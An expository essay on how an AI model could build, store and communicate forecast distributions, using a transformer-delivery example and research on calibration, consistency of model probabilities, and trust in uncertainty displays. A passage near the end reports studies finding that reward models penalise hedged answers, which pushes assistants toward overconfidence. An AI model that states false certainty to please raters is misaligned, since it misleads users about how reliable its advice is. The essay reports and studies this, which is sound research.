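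In the second experiment, 19 forecasts were close together and one stood apart. People almost ignored the outlier when it was the warmest forecast. When it was the coldest, they gave it about 36% of the weight on average, though roughly two in five people seemed to disregard it. In the COVID experiment, by contrast, high outliers seemed to pull people's estimates upwards. The results may differ because one forecast in 20 is easier to dismiss than two in ten, or because the experiments used different charts. An assistant that only lists rival forecasts can't predict which of them the manager will act on.

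The alternative is to combine the forecasts into one distribution, but the decision can depend on how they are combined. Suppose three systems put the chance of waiting more than 40 weeks at 3%, 8% and 30%. The factory that would lose $400,000 in that case should pay the $50,000 rental if the chance is above 12.5%. It would therefore rent if it used the average of the three forecasts (13.7%) or the worst one (30%), but not if it used the median (8%).

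Averaging gives the manager one set of probabilities for any decision, and there is evidence that combining forecasts improves them. Yang and colleagues cite research in which the CDC's median-based forecasts of COVID-19 deaths were better calibrated than those of most individual models. But as Sarma and colleagues note, treating every forecast as equally likely is a strong assumption, and the result depends on the number of forecasts. If two more systems copy the one that gave 3%, they add no new information, but the average falls to 9.4% and the factory should no longer rent. This is a risk with AI systems, which may share much of their training data.

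Whether to keep forecasts separate should depend on why they disagree. If one system gives 30% because it assumes a strike and another gives 3% because it assumes no strike, averaging them loses the information the manager needs when the dockers vote. The assistant should present these as two branches of a tree, each with a probability. If the systems made the same assumptions and differ for reasons nobody can identify, the manager has nothing to watch for, and a combined distribution is more useful. The assistant should still mention the 30%, because a large disagreement may be a reason to look for better information before spending $50,000.

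### Seeing a strike and preventing one

So far, the manager has only observed whether there is a strike. They may also want to know what would happen if the factory helped to prevent one, perhaps by joining other importers in paying for the dockers' rise. The answer can be different, because whatever leads to a strike may also delay ships on its own. In this example, a congested port makes dockers overworked and angry, and it also slows deliveries:

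| Of 1,000 orders | Number | More than 40 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Congested port, strike | 160 | 72 |
| Congested port, no strike | 40 | 6 |
| Clear port, strike | 40 | 1 |
| Clear port, no strike | 760 | 0 |

The totals match the earlier forecast, with 73 late deliveries among the 200 orders with a strike and 6 among the 800 without one. A manager who observes that there is no strike should therefore put the chance of a late delivery at 6 in 800, or 0.75%. But if the importers prevent every strike, 200 of the 1,000 orders still go through a congested port, where 15% are late even without a strike. That makes 30 late deliveries, or 3% of all orders.

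The difference is just as large in the other direction. If the factory caused a strike, for example by hiring a haulier the union objects to, the chance of a long wait would be about 11%, not 36%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation marks the difference with the word "do":

P(late | strike) = Σ P(late | strike, c) × P(c | strike)

P(late | do(strike)) = Σ P(late | strike, c) × P(c)

Here c is the state of the port, congested or clear. News of a strike raises the chance of congestion from 20% to 80%, but causing a strike leaves it at 20%.

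This mistake could lead the factory with $1 million at stake to overpay for preventing a strike. The factory currently expects to pay $50,000 for the standby transformer. If its manager thinks that preventing a strike would cut the chance of a long wait to 0.75%, the expected loss without a rental falls to $7,500, and prevention seems worth up to $42,500. The correct chance is 3%, which makes the expected loss $30,000 and prevention worth at most $20,000, assuming the manager can't find out whether the port is congested.

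Central banks have the same problem, because they set the interest rates on which their forecasts depend. High interest rates often accompany high inflation because central banks raise rates in response to it, but this doesn't mean raising rates would increase inflation. Peter Westaway points out in Aikman and Barwell's collection that share prices and exchange rates already reflect the interest rates that markets expect, so a scenario with a different path for rates would also have to change those prices from the first day.

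A table of strikes and waiting times, however accurate, can't show the effect of preventing a strike because it doesn't include the port's congestion. The assistant can estimate that effect by running the simulation again with strikes switched off and the congestion left as it was. If it instead keeps only the simulated histories without a strike, the result shows what to expect after observing that there isn't one. So when a manager asks, "What if there's no strike?", the assistant should first ask whether they expect the dispute to end by itself or are thinking of paying to end it.

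## Can a language model hold a distribution and answer questions from it?

An assistant that can rerun its simulation doesn't have to foresee every question about the transformer. The manager can ask on Monday about the chance of a wait of more than 40 weeks and on Thursday, after a call from the insurer, about the chance of a wait of more than 33. But the manager can safely combine the two answers only if both come from the same forecast, and a language model alone doesn't ensure that they do.

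### Fresh answers and stored cases

Chatbots usually answer each question separately. The model looks up or recalls whatever seems relevant, reasons about it and writes a probability. It does the same for the next question, perhaps in a new conversation without the earlier answers. Each answer may be reasonable, but nothing ensures that the answers are consistent with each other.

The alternative is to fix the distribution before answering anything:

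1. The assistant gathers evidence and decides which quantities matter, such as the strike and the wait.
2. It writes down a distribution for them as a set of quantiles, a formula or a table of simulated cases, and saves it outside the conversation with its date and assumptions.
3. When the manager asks a question, the assistant translates it into a calculation, such as "keep the rows with a strike and count the waits above 40 weeks".
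4. A program does the calculation, and the assistant reports the result.
5. When news arrives, the assistant revises the saved distribution and corrects any earlier answers that the news has changed.

Suppose the manager asks four questions in separate conversations. The table compares invented but plausible fresh answers with answers from 1,000 stored cases.

| Question | Fresh answer | Stored cases |
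|---|---|---|
| How likely is a wait of more than 40 weeks? | 8% | 79 of 1,000 (8%) |
| How likely is a strike? | 20% | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| How likely is the long wait if there is a strike? | 60% | 73 of 200 (36%) |
| How likely is the long wait if there isn't? | 3% | 6 of 800 (0.75%) |

The factory that would lose $400,000 should rent a standby transformer if the chance of a long wait exceeds 12.5%. The fresh answer to the first question is 8%, which is too low to justify renting, but the other three fresh answers combine to 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 3% = 14.4%, which is high enough. The decision therefore depends on which questions the manager asks. Stored cases can't produce this contradiction, because the 79 late deliveries are always the same 73 rows with a strike and 6 without one.

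The form of the stored distribution determines which questions the assistant can answer from it. A list of quantiles is enough for questions about thresholds for the wait, but the assistant needs a rule for values between and beyond the listed ones. The two lognormal curves and the 20% give the exact chance for any threshold, with or without a strike. A table of cases gives slightly rougher answers, but anyone can use it by filtering and counting.

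A manager may also ask about something the table leaves out, such as a steel shortage. The assistant can add a steel column, choosing each entry to fit the wait already in that row, so the earlier answers stay the same. If thinking about steel convinces it that the original waits were wrong, it should replace the table and tell the manager which answers have changed.

### Simulated cases as shared data

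The management scientist Sam Savage has long urged organisations to share simulated cases as ordinary data, a practice he calls probability management. An analyst simulates a quantity and saves the results as a column of perhaps 1,000 values, which Savage calls a stochastic information packet, or SIP. Colleagues can put the column into their own spreadsheets and answer questions that the first analyst never considered.

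For example, the factory's finance director may want to know how many extra weeks of generator rental to budget for. The rental contract ends in week 26 and the mean wait is 22 weeks, so a budget based on the mean includes no extra weeks. With the column of waits, the director can subtract 26 from each value, replace negative results with zero and average the results, which gives about 2.9 extra weeks. Savage calls the mistake of planning with an average "the flaw of averages".

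When analysts share several columns of simulated results, each row must describe the same simulated future in every column. Suppose the factory has also ordered switchgear through the same port. Its chances of a long wait, with and without a strike, are the same as the first order's, and only a strike links the two deliveries. If both orders are simulated together, so that any strike in a row affects both, they both take more than 40 weeks in about 2.6% of rows. If somebody simulates the switchgear separately and puts the results in the next column, the figure falls to 0.6%. Checking the columns one at a time wouldn't reveal the mistake, because each is correct by itself.

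### What happens when people draw the whole distribution

People also give more accurate answers when they set out a whole distribution first. In an experiment published in 2014, Daniel Goldstein and David Rothschild showed 619 people 100 numbers between 1 and 10, each for 0.6 seconds. The numbers came from one of six distributions, some of them skewed. Participants then predicted a new sample of 100 from the same distribution. One group placed 100 virtual balls in ten columns, and a computer calculated the statistics from where they put them. Other groups stated statistics directly, such as the mean or the values of the 1st, 11th and 50th balls in order of size.

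| | Drew the distribution | Stated the quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in a quantile | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Quantiles exactly right | 49% | 26% |
| Average share of outcomes inside an 80% range | 82% | 48% |

About 60% of the people who stated quantiles contradicted themselves, for example by giving the 75th ball a lower value than the 50th. The drawing tool made that impossible, but this wasn't its only benefit. After the researchers removed everyone who had made such a mistake, the stated quantiles still had a 26% larger average error than the drawn distributions. Goldstein and Rothschild suggest that placing all 100 balls may lead people to recall extreme values as well as typical ones.

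The participants had just seen 100 examples, while an assistant forecasting the wait for a transformer has to construct the distribution from scattered evidence. The form of the question may also matter less to a language model. *OpenEstimate* tested models from 2024 and 2025 on quantities such as the average weight of adults with diabetes. It made no important difference whether the models gave the parameters of a curve or five quantiles, but *OpenEstimate* didn't test anything like placing 100 balls.

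### How good are the distributions?

A stored distribution is useful only if it was reasonable when it was stored. *QuantSightBench* asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from the news, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The outcomes became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and the models could search about 320,000 earlier articles.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave 90% intervals that contained the outcome 79% of the time. The figure was 75% for GPT-5.4 and 62% for the worst model, DeepSeek v3.2. If misses fell equally on both sides, outcomes exceeded even Gemini's 95% quantile about twice as often as they should have. If outcomes were normally distributed around the centre of the interval, Gemini's intervals would have to be about 30% wider to contain 90% of them.

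The models gave wider intervals when their estimates were further off, so the widths partly reflected how hard each question was. They did worst with large quantities. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of outcomes between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so the latest releases probably do better still.

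*OpenEstimate* graded models' whole distributions instead of intervals and found them about as informative as five observations from the underlying data. The models' confidence was also only weakly related to their accuracy. Five observations can still help someone who has none, and combining a model's distribution with real data usually gave better estimates than the data alone.

If an assistant's distributions are regularly too narrow, it can correct the stored distribution once instead of adjusting every answer. *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* (2026) does this for rainfall forecasts that each consist of 50 simulated outcomes. The method produces one corrected cumulative distribution, and every quantile, threshold probability and new simulated case comes from it. But the correction used about 2,400 past forecasts with known outcomes. An assistant has no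 such record for transformers, so it would have to learn the correction from its forecasts of other quantities, where its errors may differ.

### Do separate answers agree?

The contradiction in the transformer example was invented, but real models produce similar ones. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) divided the possible next-day returns on a stock into four ranges. They asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, for the probability of each range and combination of ranges, with each of the 14 questions in a separate session.

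They measured contradictions by imagining a gambler who bets against the model at its own probabilities. Suppose an assistant gives a long wait an 8% chance and a strike followed by a long wait 12%. The gambler buys a ticket from the assistant for 8 cents that pays $1 if the wait is long, and sells it a ticket for 12 cents that pays $1 if there is a strike and then a long wait. Whatever happens, the gambler makes at least 4 cents on the two $1 tickets, or 2 cents per dollar of possible payout. These bets are called a Dutch book. The largest guaranteed profit also shows how far the probabilities are from being consistent. The assistant would have to move at least one of them by at least 2 percentage points, for example by changing both to 10%.

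The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate. An error of 0.2 percentage points would rarely change a manager's decision, but GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions were at least one percentage point for 6 of the 100 combinations of stock and date, which matters when the correct figure is 2.3%.

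Andrews and Sarkar ran further tests on GPT-OSS-120B alone. Its contradictions grew when they added questions about two stocks or several days together, which resemble questions about a strike and a delay. They also grew when the user added an irrelevant remark, such as that their phone battery was at 70%. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same every time. Asking all 14 questions at once removed nearly all the contradictions. An assistant that sets out a whole distribution before answering does something similar, but before it knows the questions.

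The earlier *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found more positive results, with most models already dealing reliably with prediction markets where one outcome rules out or implies another. The results may differ because the tasks differed, or because a model is more consistent when shown related outcomes together.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried to correct a language model's answers after it had generated them. They gave GPT-5.1 a news search and asked it how likely real events were, along with related questions such as how likely each event was not to happen. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the sums were off by about 22 percentage points (the square root of the average squared error). Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to revise the probabilities after reading the answers to each group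 of related questions and the reasoning behind them.

| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in violations where chances should add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten fresh answers | −6.6% | −42% |
| Arithmetic adjustment to the nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model told to reconcile the answers | +4.0% | −100% |

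Without the reasoning, the trained model improved the Brier score by only 2.7%, which suggests that contradictions are worth investigating. An assistant that gets both 8% and 14.4% for the probability of the same long wait would do better to ask why they differ than to settle on a figure in between. It might discover that the 60% estimate for a long wait after a strike was based on the assumption that the strike would last for months.

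Models seem better at calculating from a distribution than at keeping separate answers consistent. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested how models revise probabilities as evidence arrives. For one task, they invented classes of protein and laboratory tests, specified how the results depended on the class, and compared the models' probabilities with the correct ones after each test. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities in the simpler version and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they came close to the correct probabilities in a harder version that has no exact formula. An assistant could therefore probably update its table correctly after a strike vote, but it would have to come up with its own starting probabilities, which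 the researchers supplied in this task.

### Can a model summarise its own answers?

If an assistant could accurately describe its uncertainty from memory, it wouldn't need the stored cases. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested this with factual questions. They had a model answer each question 50 times and write a summary of the answers it might give. Then they hid a word in another of its answers and had a second model guess the word, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. Their measure, SelfReflect, rates a summary as better when the two sets of guesses are closer.

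Summaries that models wrote directly were generally no better than the model's single most likely answer, and for all four reasoning models they were worse. One large model without special reasoning training often listed several possibilities when it would have given the same answer every time. Having the model produce 20 answers first and then describe them improved the summaries for all four reasoning models and 15 of the 16 others. These were open models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may describe themselves better, but the result still supports writing down cases before summarising them.

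A model asked 20 times how long the transformer will take might write "about 19 weeks" every time, even though the forecast covers a wide range of waits. To get simulated waits that reflect that range, the assistant should write a program that draws them from the forecast distribution.

Even when answers vary, the share that agree isn't a reliable estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, questions about short passages and then removed the passages. On the questions that depended most on the passage, the share of correct answers fell to 5%, but the most common answer still made up 52% of the replies. Without a passage about American football, the model took "AFC" to refer to Asian football in every reply shown, and repeating a question can't reveal an error that the model makes every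 time. Neither experiment compared a model's stated distribution for a number with the spread of its repeated guesses, so it remains unclear how closely the two match.

### Letting people inspect the uncertainty

Several new interfaces let people look into an AI system's uncertainty instead of just reading a confidence score. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared designs with 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions. Everyone saw an AI answer to each question, and half of these answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others had one of these displays:

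- a bar with a single score for the whole answer;
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score;
- the answer with uncertain words shaded red, exact scores on hovering, and a slider for choosing which words to highlight.

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, which doesn't help when half its answers are wrong. The bar and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers but didn't change how often they agreed with the AI. People with the diagram did fewer web searches and opened fewer links, perhaps because reading the arguments already felt like checking the answer.

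Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, had more success with a tool that guides people through a long AI answer. It picks out doubtful passages, ranks them, explains why each may be wrong and suggests what to do about it. Eighteen people checked answers with this tool and with ordinary confidence markers, and could do only a limited amount of checking. With the tool, they checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding.

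Both studies used written answers about facts, and participants in the medical study could only inspect what the researchers had prepared. A manager with a table of simulated waits could ask a new question and get a new number. Hogarth and Soyer's experiments are closer to that situation. People in them made better inferences after running simulations themselves, but they didn't have to turn their own questions into calculations. An assistant that turns the manager's questions into calculations should repeat the question in its answer, for example by saying "of the 200 cases with a strike, 73 take more than 40 weeks", so that the manager can notice a misunderstanding.

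### What the manager won't think to ask

A manager who thinks 37 weeks is the longest possible wait has no reason to ask about week 52, however well the assistant answers questions. The assistant therefore has to volunteer some of the distribution, and it needs a way to choose which parts.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, offer a method for deciding when an assistant should ask its user a question. The model estimates how much the user's reply would improve its final action, averaged over the possible replies, and asks only if this gain outweighs the burden on the user. They tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

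We can use the same reasoning for telling. The assistant guesses what the manager would do without a message (action a₀) and with it (action a₁), and uses its own forecast p to compare the results:

value of a message = Σ p(y) × [u(a₁, y) − u(a₀, y)] − cost of reading it

Suppose the manager of the factory with $1 million at stake has read "11 to 37 weeks" and believes nothing longer can happen. The table leaves out the time and effort of reading, and it covers only the case where the manager will know about any strike before the deadline for renting.

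| Message | What the manager does | Expected cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Goes without a standby transformer | $78,000 | |
| "The median is 19 weeks" | Goes without | $78,000 | $0 |
| "There is an 8% chance of more than 40 weeks" | Rents now | $50,000 | $28,000 |
| "A strike has a 20% chance. The chance of more than 40 weeks is 36% with a strike and 0.7% without" | Waits, and rents only if there is a strike | $16,000 | $62,000 |

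The median is no help with this decision, although most people would ask for it. Without being asked, the assistant should tell the manager the chance of a very long wait and the cause that changes that chance most. With stored cases, it can repeat the calculation for many thresholds, causes and possible losses before it writes anything.

A message can also do harm, because real readers may misuse it. If the assistant warns only that "a strike could delay the transformer beyond 40 weeks", the manager of the factory with $400,000 at stake may rent, which costs about $19,000 more on average than not renting. A warning about the tail should therefore say how likely it is.

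Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether a long delay would cost the manager $400,000 or $1 million, considers the two equally likely, and has to recommend one action. Renting costs $50,000 and is slightly better on average. If the assistant first asks what a long delay would cost, it can recommend renting only when the answer is $1 million. This lowers the average cost to about $41,000, a saving of about $9,000. Stating the 7.8% chance of a long delay saves just as much if the manager knows their own loss and can compare that chance with the one above which renting is worthwhile.

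These calculations can't find dangers that the stored cases leave out. If the supplier stays in business in every simulated case, the assistant will assign no value to a warning about bankruptcy. It should therefore also state its main assumptions, including that one, so a manager who has heard rumours about the supplier knows to ask about them.

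## Does showing uncertainty cost an advisor trust?

If an assistant volunteers an 8% chance of a very long wait and then lists its assumptions, the manager may conclude that it doesn't know the answer. According to a 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues, scientists and policymakers commonly assume that admitting uncertainty signals incompetence, encourages critics and lowers trust. The review also cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill for the opposite view, that openness may build trust.

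Some evidence suggests that showing uncertainty can cost an advisor trust. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, reviews experiments in which people preferred advisors who gave precise estimates. Ranges made some people doubt an advisor's competence, while others thought an advisor who gave them was more honest. A range might also weaken good advice if a manager who would have acted on "19 weeks" puts off the decision after reading "11 to 37 weeks".

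### Trust, agreement and warranted reliance

Trust in the source is an attitude, such as the manager's belief that the assistant is honest and competent. Agreement means that the manager's own estimate or choice matches the assistant's. Warranted reliance, which *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) calls appropriate reliance, means that the manager follows the assistant's advice when it is accurate and departs from it when it isn't.

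A manager can trust the assistant and still disagree with it. If a cousin at the port says the strike is off, the manager should plan for 17 weeks instead of 19, even if the assistant is honest and competent. People can also agree too much, as they did with the shaded words in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. An advisor might win trust and agreement by hiding uncertainty, but the manager's decisions improve only if the manager is right to rely on the advisor.

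### Numerical ranges and vague caveats

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct tests of trust. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, or a sentence saying the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives average trust on a seven-point scale.

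| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem more uncertain but caused no statistically significant change in trust. The vague caveat clearly lowered trust in the number and slightly lowered trust in the writers. Three further experiments gave similar results for the number, but the effect on trust in the source was inconsistent. When all four experiments were combined, the range slightly lowered trust in the number, and the caveat's effect was more than three times as large. The word "estimated" did not lower trust, probably because it didn't make the number seem less certain.

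One of the experiments used migration figures, a more divisive subject. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but a range or caveat affected them no differently from anyone else. In a field test, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website answered questions about an article on unemployment. Including the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" alongside the rate of 3.9% didn't measurably change their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

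It can be reasonable to trust a number slightly less when it is uncertain. As van der Bles and colleagues point out, someone who had assumed the unemployment figure was exact has good reason to trust it less after seeing a range. The range would hurt the advisor unfairly only if people also thought the advisor less competent or honest, and the ranges had almost no effect on those judgments.

These figures described the present, and people may judge a forecast differently. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) therefore gave 2,309 British adults either the current number of daily COVID-19 deaths or a forecast for the following week. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, and some participants also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The range didn't lower trust in the forecast or its source. A vague caveat lowered trust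 in the number but not in its source.

However, the range didn't make the figures seem any more uncertain in this study either, so many participants may have paid it little attention, in which case it would neither lower their trust nor inform them. The larger study in the same paper, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, found that a range made a current hospitalisation rate seem slightly more uncertain and lowered trust in the rate by 0.15 points out of seven. Trust in the source didn't fall significantly.

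Kerr and colleagues found no format that increased trust, so their results don't support O'Neill's hope. They also cite an experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally. Overall, an assistant probably risks little trust by writing "11 to 37 weeks", and less than it would by writing "about 19 weeks, but this is uncertain".

### When a spread weakens a forecast's influence

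Rholes and Petersen (2020), in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, found a clearer drawback to showing uncertainty. Participants in groups of seven forecast inflation in a laboratory economy, where each group's median forecasts helped determine actual inflation. A computerised central bank gave some groups no forecast, some a point forecast for the next five periods, and some the same forecast with a band of one standard deviation on either side.

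When the bank gave no forecast, 14% of people new to the task forecast the next period's inflation as a fully rational person would. The share rose to 86% when they saw the point forecast, but only to 57% when they saw the band. People who saw the band also gave the bank's forecast less credence, made larger errors and were less sure of their own forecasts.

Much of the point forecast's advantage came from helping people coordinate. Because inflation depended on what the group expected, each person benefited from following the bank's forecast if others did too. When Rholes and Petersen gave each participant a separate economy, people followed the bank's forecasts significantly less. A manager's expectations don't affect when a transformer arrives, so an assistant forecasting the delivery wouldn't sacrifice this kind of coordination by showing its uncertainty.

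### What happens after a miss

The Bank of England study by McMahon and colleagues first compared chart formats, then tracked people's expectations through a forecast that turned out wrong. This second part has 1,598 observations from about 800 people, recruited to be representative of the British public. Each person went through four stages twice, once with a point forecast and once with a fan chart. The fan covered 70% of outcomes for some people and 90% for others. At every stage, participants forecast inflation and gave a range they thought would almost certainly include the outcome. Accurate forecasts earned them money.

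The table shows how many participants were within half a percentage point of the best possible forecast for the final year.

| Stage | New information | Share within half a point |
|---|---|---|
| A | Twelve years of inflation and the central bank's past forecasts | 65% |
| B | The bank's forecast for the next three years | 90% |
| C | Actual inflation in the first of those years | 65% |
| D | The bank's new forecast for the remaining two years | 84% |

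A single miss undid the whole effect of the first forecast, and the new forecast restored only part of that effect. McMahon and colleagues chose the size and direction of the miss at random. They call a miss "unlucky" if it moved inflation away from the bank's forecast for the final year.

The next table shows how much further from the best forecast people were with a fan chart than with a point forecast, in percentage points of inflation. A negative number means people were closer with the fan chart. The last column uses only each person's first run, because someone who has seen a fan chart may treat a later point forecast more cautiously.

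| When | Both runs | First run only |
|---|---|---|
| After the first forecast | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| After any miss | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| After an unlucky miss | −0.05 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| After a large unlucky miss | −0.12 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| After a large unlucky miss with inflation too high | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| After the new forecast | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.04 (not significant) |

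Fan charts therefore reduced trust slightly at first but preserved more of it after the worst misses. McMahon and colleagues compare them to insurance and conclude that the benefit is about five times the initial loss. But that loss comes with every fan chart, while the large benefit comes only after the most damaging kind of miss. Averaged over all the misses in the experiment, fan charts made no clear difference. The case for them depends on bad misses doing an advisor disproportionate harm, which is plausible, but this experiment didn't measure it.

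Participants in the experiment also weren't asked whether they trusted the bank. McMahon and colleagues interpret the drift after a miss as a loss of credibility, but participants may have overreacted to the latest inflation figure. A fan chart could reduce that overreaction by showing that such a figure was always possible, without changing anyone's opinion of the bank.

Fan charts also led people to expect more uncertainty. Between 65% and 75% of participants gave ranges narrower than the middle half of past inflation rates, which spanned 1.25 points. If outcomes follow a normal curve, a range with a 95% chance of including the outcome is nearly three times as wide as the middle half. When people first saw the charts, the 90% fan widened their ranges by about 0.12 points on average, while the 70% fan had no clear effect. After a large, unlucky miss in which inflation was too high, people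 who had seen the 90% fan gave ranges about 0.18 points wider than people who had seen a point forecast.

These are improvements, but people's ranges remained far too narrow. The payments may partly explain this, because a narrower range earned more if it contained the outcome. Many people also kept the default range of 1.4 points at first, then narrowed it when they saw the bank's forecast. Even so, the results suggest that an advisor should show a wide band to get readers to expect large surprises. The width of the fan made no significant difference to the protection it gave after a miss.

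The simulated economy leaves out much of what determines a real forecaster's reputation. Its central bank always made the best possible forecast, and 90% of simulated outcomes fell inside its 90% fan. There were no rival forecasters, newspapers or politicians, and participants saw only one new miss in each run. They also couldn't stop listening, as McMahon and colleagues note real people may do after a bad miss.

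### Blame when the unlikely happens

Jenkins and colleagues tested how an apparent error affects a forecaster's credibility. In their first experiment, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast of the chance that lava would travel 3.5 km, given as "unlikely", "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)". They rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after learning that the lava had gone further than 3.5 km.

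Credibility fell with every wording when the event happened, most with "unlikely" alone and least with "20%" alone. Putting the word before the number also did significantly worse than using the number alone. A second experiment, about floods and forest fires, also found that the word did worse. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that "unlikely" makes people focus on the event not happening, so they feel misled when it happens. In related experiments, many people completed sentences such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km" with distances greater than any that had occurred.

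Forecasters who gave the probability as a range, such as "10–30%" or "15–25%", lost about as much credibility as those who said "20%". An earlier experiment by Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010), which Jenkins and colleagues review, found that people blamed a forecaster less for failing to predict a terrorist attack if the forecast had given a range of probabilities. Neither result shows how people react to a range of outcomes, such as 11 to 37 weeks. The flood and lava experiments by Teigen and colleagues suggest that people are forgiving when the outcome falls inside such a range and harsh when it falls outside.

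If the transformer takes 42 weeks, an assistant that wrote "an 8% chance of more than 40 weeks" should therefore keep more credibility than one that wrote "more than 40 weeks is very unlikely". The effect on behaviour is less certain. In experiments, Jenkins and colleagues found that using a number instead of a word didn't significantly change people's decisions about evacuating or buying insurance.

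### When the advisor is an AI system

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar before-and-after test with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw a chatbot's answer to one question about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Most answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a phrase. The level of confidence shown was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

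People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of five on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The gap in ratings between right and wrong answers was just as small, so people could hardly tell which answers were right. After they found out, their trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 after high-confidence answers and by 0.41 after low-confidence ones.

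As with the fan charts, admitting uncertainty lowered trust slightly at first and reduced the later drop. But being right mattered about twelve times as much as the level of confidence. The type of sign had no detectable effect on trust once people knew whether the answer was right.

At first, people trusted percentages least, though by a small margin. This may be because a percentage can be read in different ways. Of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed, some took it as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was correct or that came from its source. "An 8% chance of more than 40 weeks" avoids this ambiguity by tying the probability to a specific outcome.

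Other experiments with AI are more favourable to stating uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites two in which reliable statements of uncertainty improved trust, satisfaction or accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues cite one in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the more impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. Relying less on wrong answers makes people's reliance better justified, though a company that measures success by how often users agree with its AI would count it as a loss.

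### Do users' ratings reward confidence?

AI companies train assistants partly on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and the assistant learns to write answers that the model scores highly. The essay *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this training teaches assistants to sound sure, because raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) also names users' preference for certainty as a cause of overconfident answers.

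*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher with this hedge than without it, but all five did the opposite. When the hedge was on the right answer instead, the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Adjusting the reward models reduced this bias, so it isn't an unavoidable result of using ratings.

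A reward model's preferences may differ from users' preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favored jargon and vague statements considerably more than people did. The results of Fein and colleagues are therefore strong evidence that training can discourage assistants from admitting doubt, but weaker evidence that users want assistants to avoid admitting it.

These studies also don't show that training pushes assistants away from stating a whole distribution. "I'm not entirely sure" is close to the vague caveats that lowered trust in statistics, while numerical ranges did little harm. Raters might also tolerate "an 80% chance of 11 to 37 weeks", but none of these studies tested that. Raters might well prefer a range that is too narrow, because people in research cited by Jenkins and colleagues considered advisors who gave narrow ranges more competent.

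The timing of ratings adds to the problem. If a rater judges the transformer forecast right after reading it, months before the delivery, the rating can reflect only how convincing the forecast sounds. In both the Bank of England experiment and the chatbot experiment, apparent certainty had its small advantage at this point. The rater never sees the forecast miss, which is when a wider one would have looked better.

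### From a central bank to an assistant

The finding about misses should partly apply here, because point forecasts of uncertain quantities nearly always miss. The transformer has about a 63% chance of arriving more than four weeks before or after week 19. An assistant that forecasts only "week 19" will usually look wrong, but it will usually look right if it gives an 80% interval. However, the manager may order only one transformer and may never tell the assistant when it arrived. A purchasing department that asks for hundreds of delivery forecasts is more like the public that follows a central bank, because it can see how often the ranges were right.

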